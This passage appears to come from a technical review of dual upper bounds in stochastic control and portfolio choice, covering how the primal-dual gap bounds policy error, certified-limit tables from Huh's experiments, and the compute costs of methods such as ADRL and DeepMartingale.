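$$\mathbb{E}[U(X)]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x>0}\{U(x)-yHx\}\Big]+y\,x_0,$$

where $U$ is the investor's utility. The inner problem is to choose one number, the final wealth, and has a closed-form solution however many assets there are.

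Suppose the value of a policy with a single action $a$ falls away from its maximum as $V^*-V(a)=\tfrac12C(a-a^*)^2$. If the primal-dual gap is $G$, then

$$|a-a^*|\le\sqrt{2G/C}.$$

With $C=1$, a gap of 0.02 allows an error of up to 0.2 in the action, and reducing that limit to 0.02 requires a gap of 0.0002. Huh proves the same square-root law for whole policies, with the error averaged over the states the policy visits and $C$ replaced by a lower bound on the curvature. The gap alone cannot give a tighter general bound, because a quadratic objective attains this one exactly.

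The error can shrink faster when the best action lies on a constraint. In the coin bet, a stake $a$ earns $0.2a$, so a stake with a gap of $G$ is within $5G$ of the best one.

The square-root law also means that the gap must be estimated very precisely. Making the policy error ten times smaller requires a gap 100 times smaller, and estimating that gap to the same relative precision by subtracting two independent simulated averages takes 10,000 times as many paths. Huh instead averages a quantity that is never negative and is zero on every path when the policy and the prices are both optimal. In a five-asset test with a known solution, this reduced the standard error from $8.5\times10^{-5}$ to $5.9\times10^{-9}$. The reduction is smaller with learned prices, which are not close enough to optimal for the quantity to reach zero.

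The next table compares the certified limit on the policy error with the actual error, which Huh calculated separately afterwards. The best possible ratio is 1, where the limit equals the actual error.

| Market | Assets | Dual prices | Certified limit divided by actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant expected returns | 5, 20 and 50 | Exact | At most 1.023 in 15 runs |
| Predictable returns | 1 | Learned | 3.76 on average in 10 runs |
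| Predictable returns | 2 | Learned | 3.95 on average in 5 runs |
| Predictable returns | 20 | Learned | 28.5 in one run |
| Predictable returns | 50 | Learned | 44.8 in one run |

Every certified limit was valid because an algebraic step turns the network's output into permitted prices. Poor training can therefore only loosen a limit. With constant returns, the limits stayed tight up to 50 assets, so a large number of actions does not in itself loosen them. That market is easy, though, because the best portfolio is the same at all times and a convex optimisation finds the exact prices without any learning.

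The limits became very loose when the prices had to depend on a changing state. The policies had small errors, about 0.004 at 20 assets and 0.003 at 50, so nearly all of the gap came from the dual. By the square-root law, the gap would have to be about 2,000 times smaller to bring the ratio of 44.8 close to 1. Longer training might help, since the selected prices came from the last checkpoint in both runs.

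A tight dual can also show that a constraint binds in the optimal policy. The constraint must bind if a policy that slightly violates it, and no other constraint, earns more than the upper bound for the original problem. With two assets, this test confirmed 111 of 374 binding constraints and produced no false positives. A looser dual confirms fewer, because the gain from relaxing the constraint has to exceed the gap between the original problem's optimal value and the upper bound.

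### What each method has to compute

| Method | One training step | Largest test |
|---|---|---|
| Direct training (Han and E) | A batch of paths, with one network evaluation per date and backpropagation through the whole chain | 52 state variables, 150 actions |
| ADRL | One path, with a search over 200 order sizes and about 40,000 network evaluations per list of orders tried | 23 state variables, 10 actions |
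| DeepMartingale | 8,192 paths, with one network evaluation per short step and one comparison per exercise date | 100 prices, exercise or wait |
| Switching extension | 4,096 paths, with one network evaluation per short step and regime, and nine comparisons per date | 100 prices, 3 regimes |
| SOC-MartNet | Network values and derivatives at sampled points, with no search over actions | 10,000 state variables |

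With 100 stocks, the switching solver makes 5,760 network evaluations per path (160 short steps in each of 12 intervals, for three regimes). This is fewer than ADRL needs to try a single list of orders. The solver can therefore train on about 12 million paths, while ADRL had used 6,000 when Chen and colleagues reported its gaps.

Dual bounds take little compute when decisions don't affect the random part of the system and each date has few options, because a short recursion then solves the inner problem exactly. Portfolio choice has many continuous actions, but its inner problem reduces to a formula for final wealth. In the trader's problem, however, each order is a continuous quantity that changes all later prices, so ADRL has to search over the whole list of orders at once, and a neural penalty can make that search non-convex.

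When a grid is feasible, learning a dual is slower than dynamic programming. Huh's complete procedure took about 19 minutes with one asset and 24 with two, mostly for training, while dynamic programming took 0.8 and 1.3 seconds. Dynamic programming was so fast because it needed only one state variable, a market predictor.

ADRL could use DeepMartingale's penalty. A network would map the state and the order to a list of numbers, and the penalty would multiply these by the next price and signal shocks. A real trader places the order before the shocks arrive, so the penalty averages zero, and no simulated draws are needed to ensure this. In the execution model, this penalty would be no worse than one built from a quadratic generating function, because that penalty is also linear in the shocks, apart from terms that do not depend on the orders. ADRL would no longer need the 2,000 draws per date,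 but it would still have to search over 200 order sizes.
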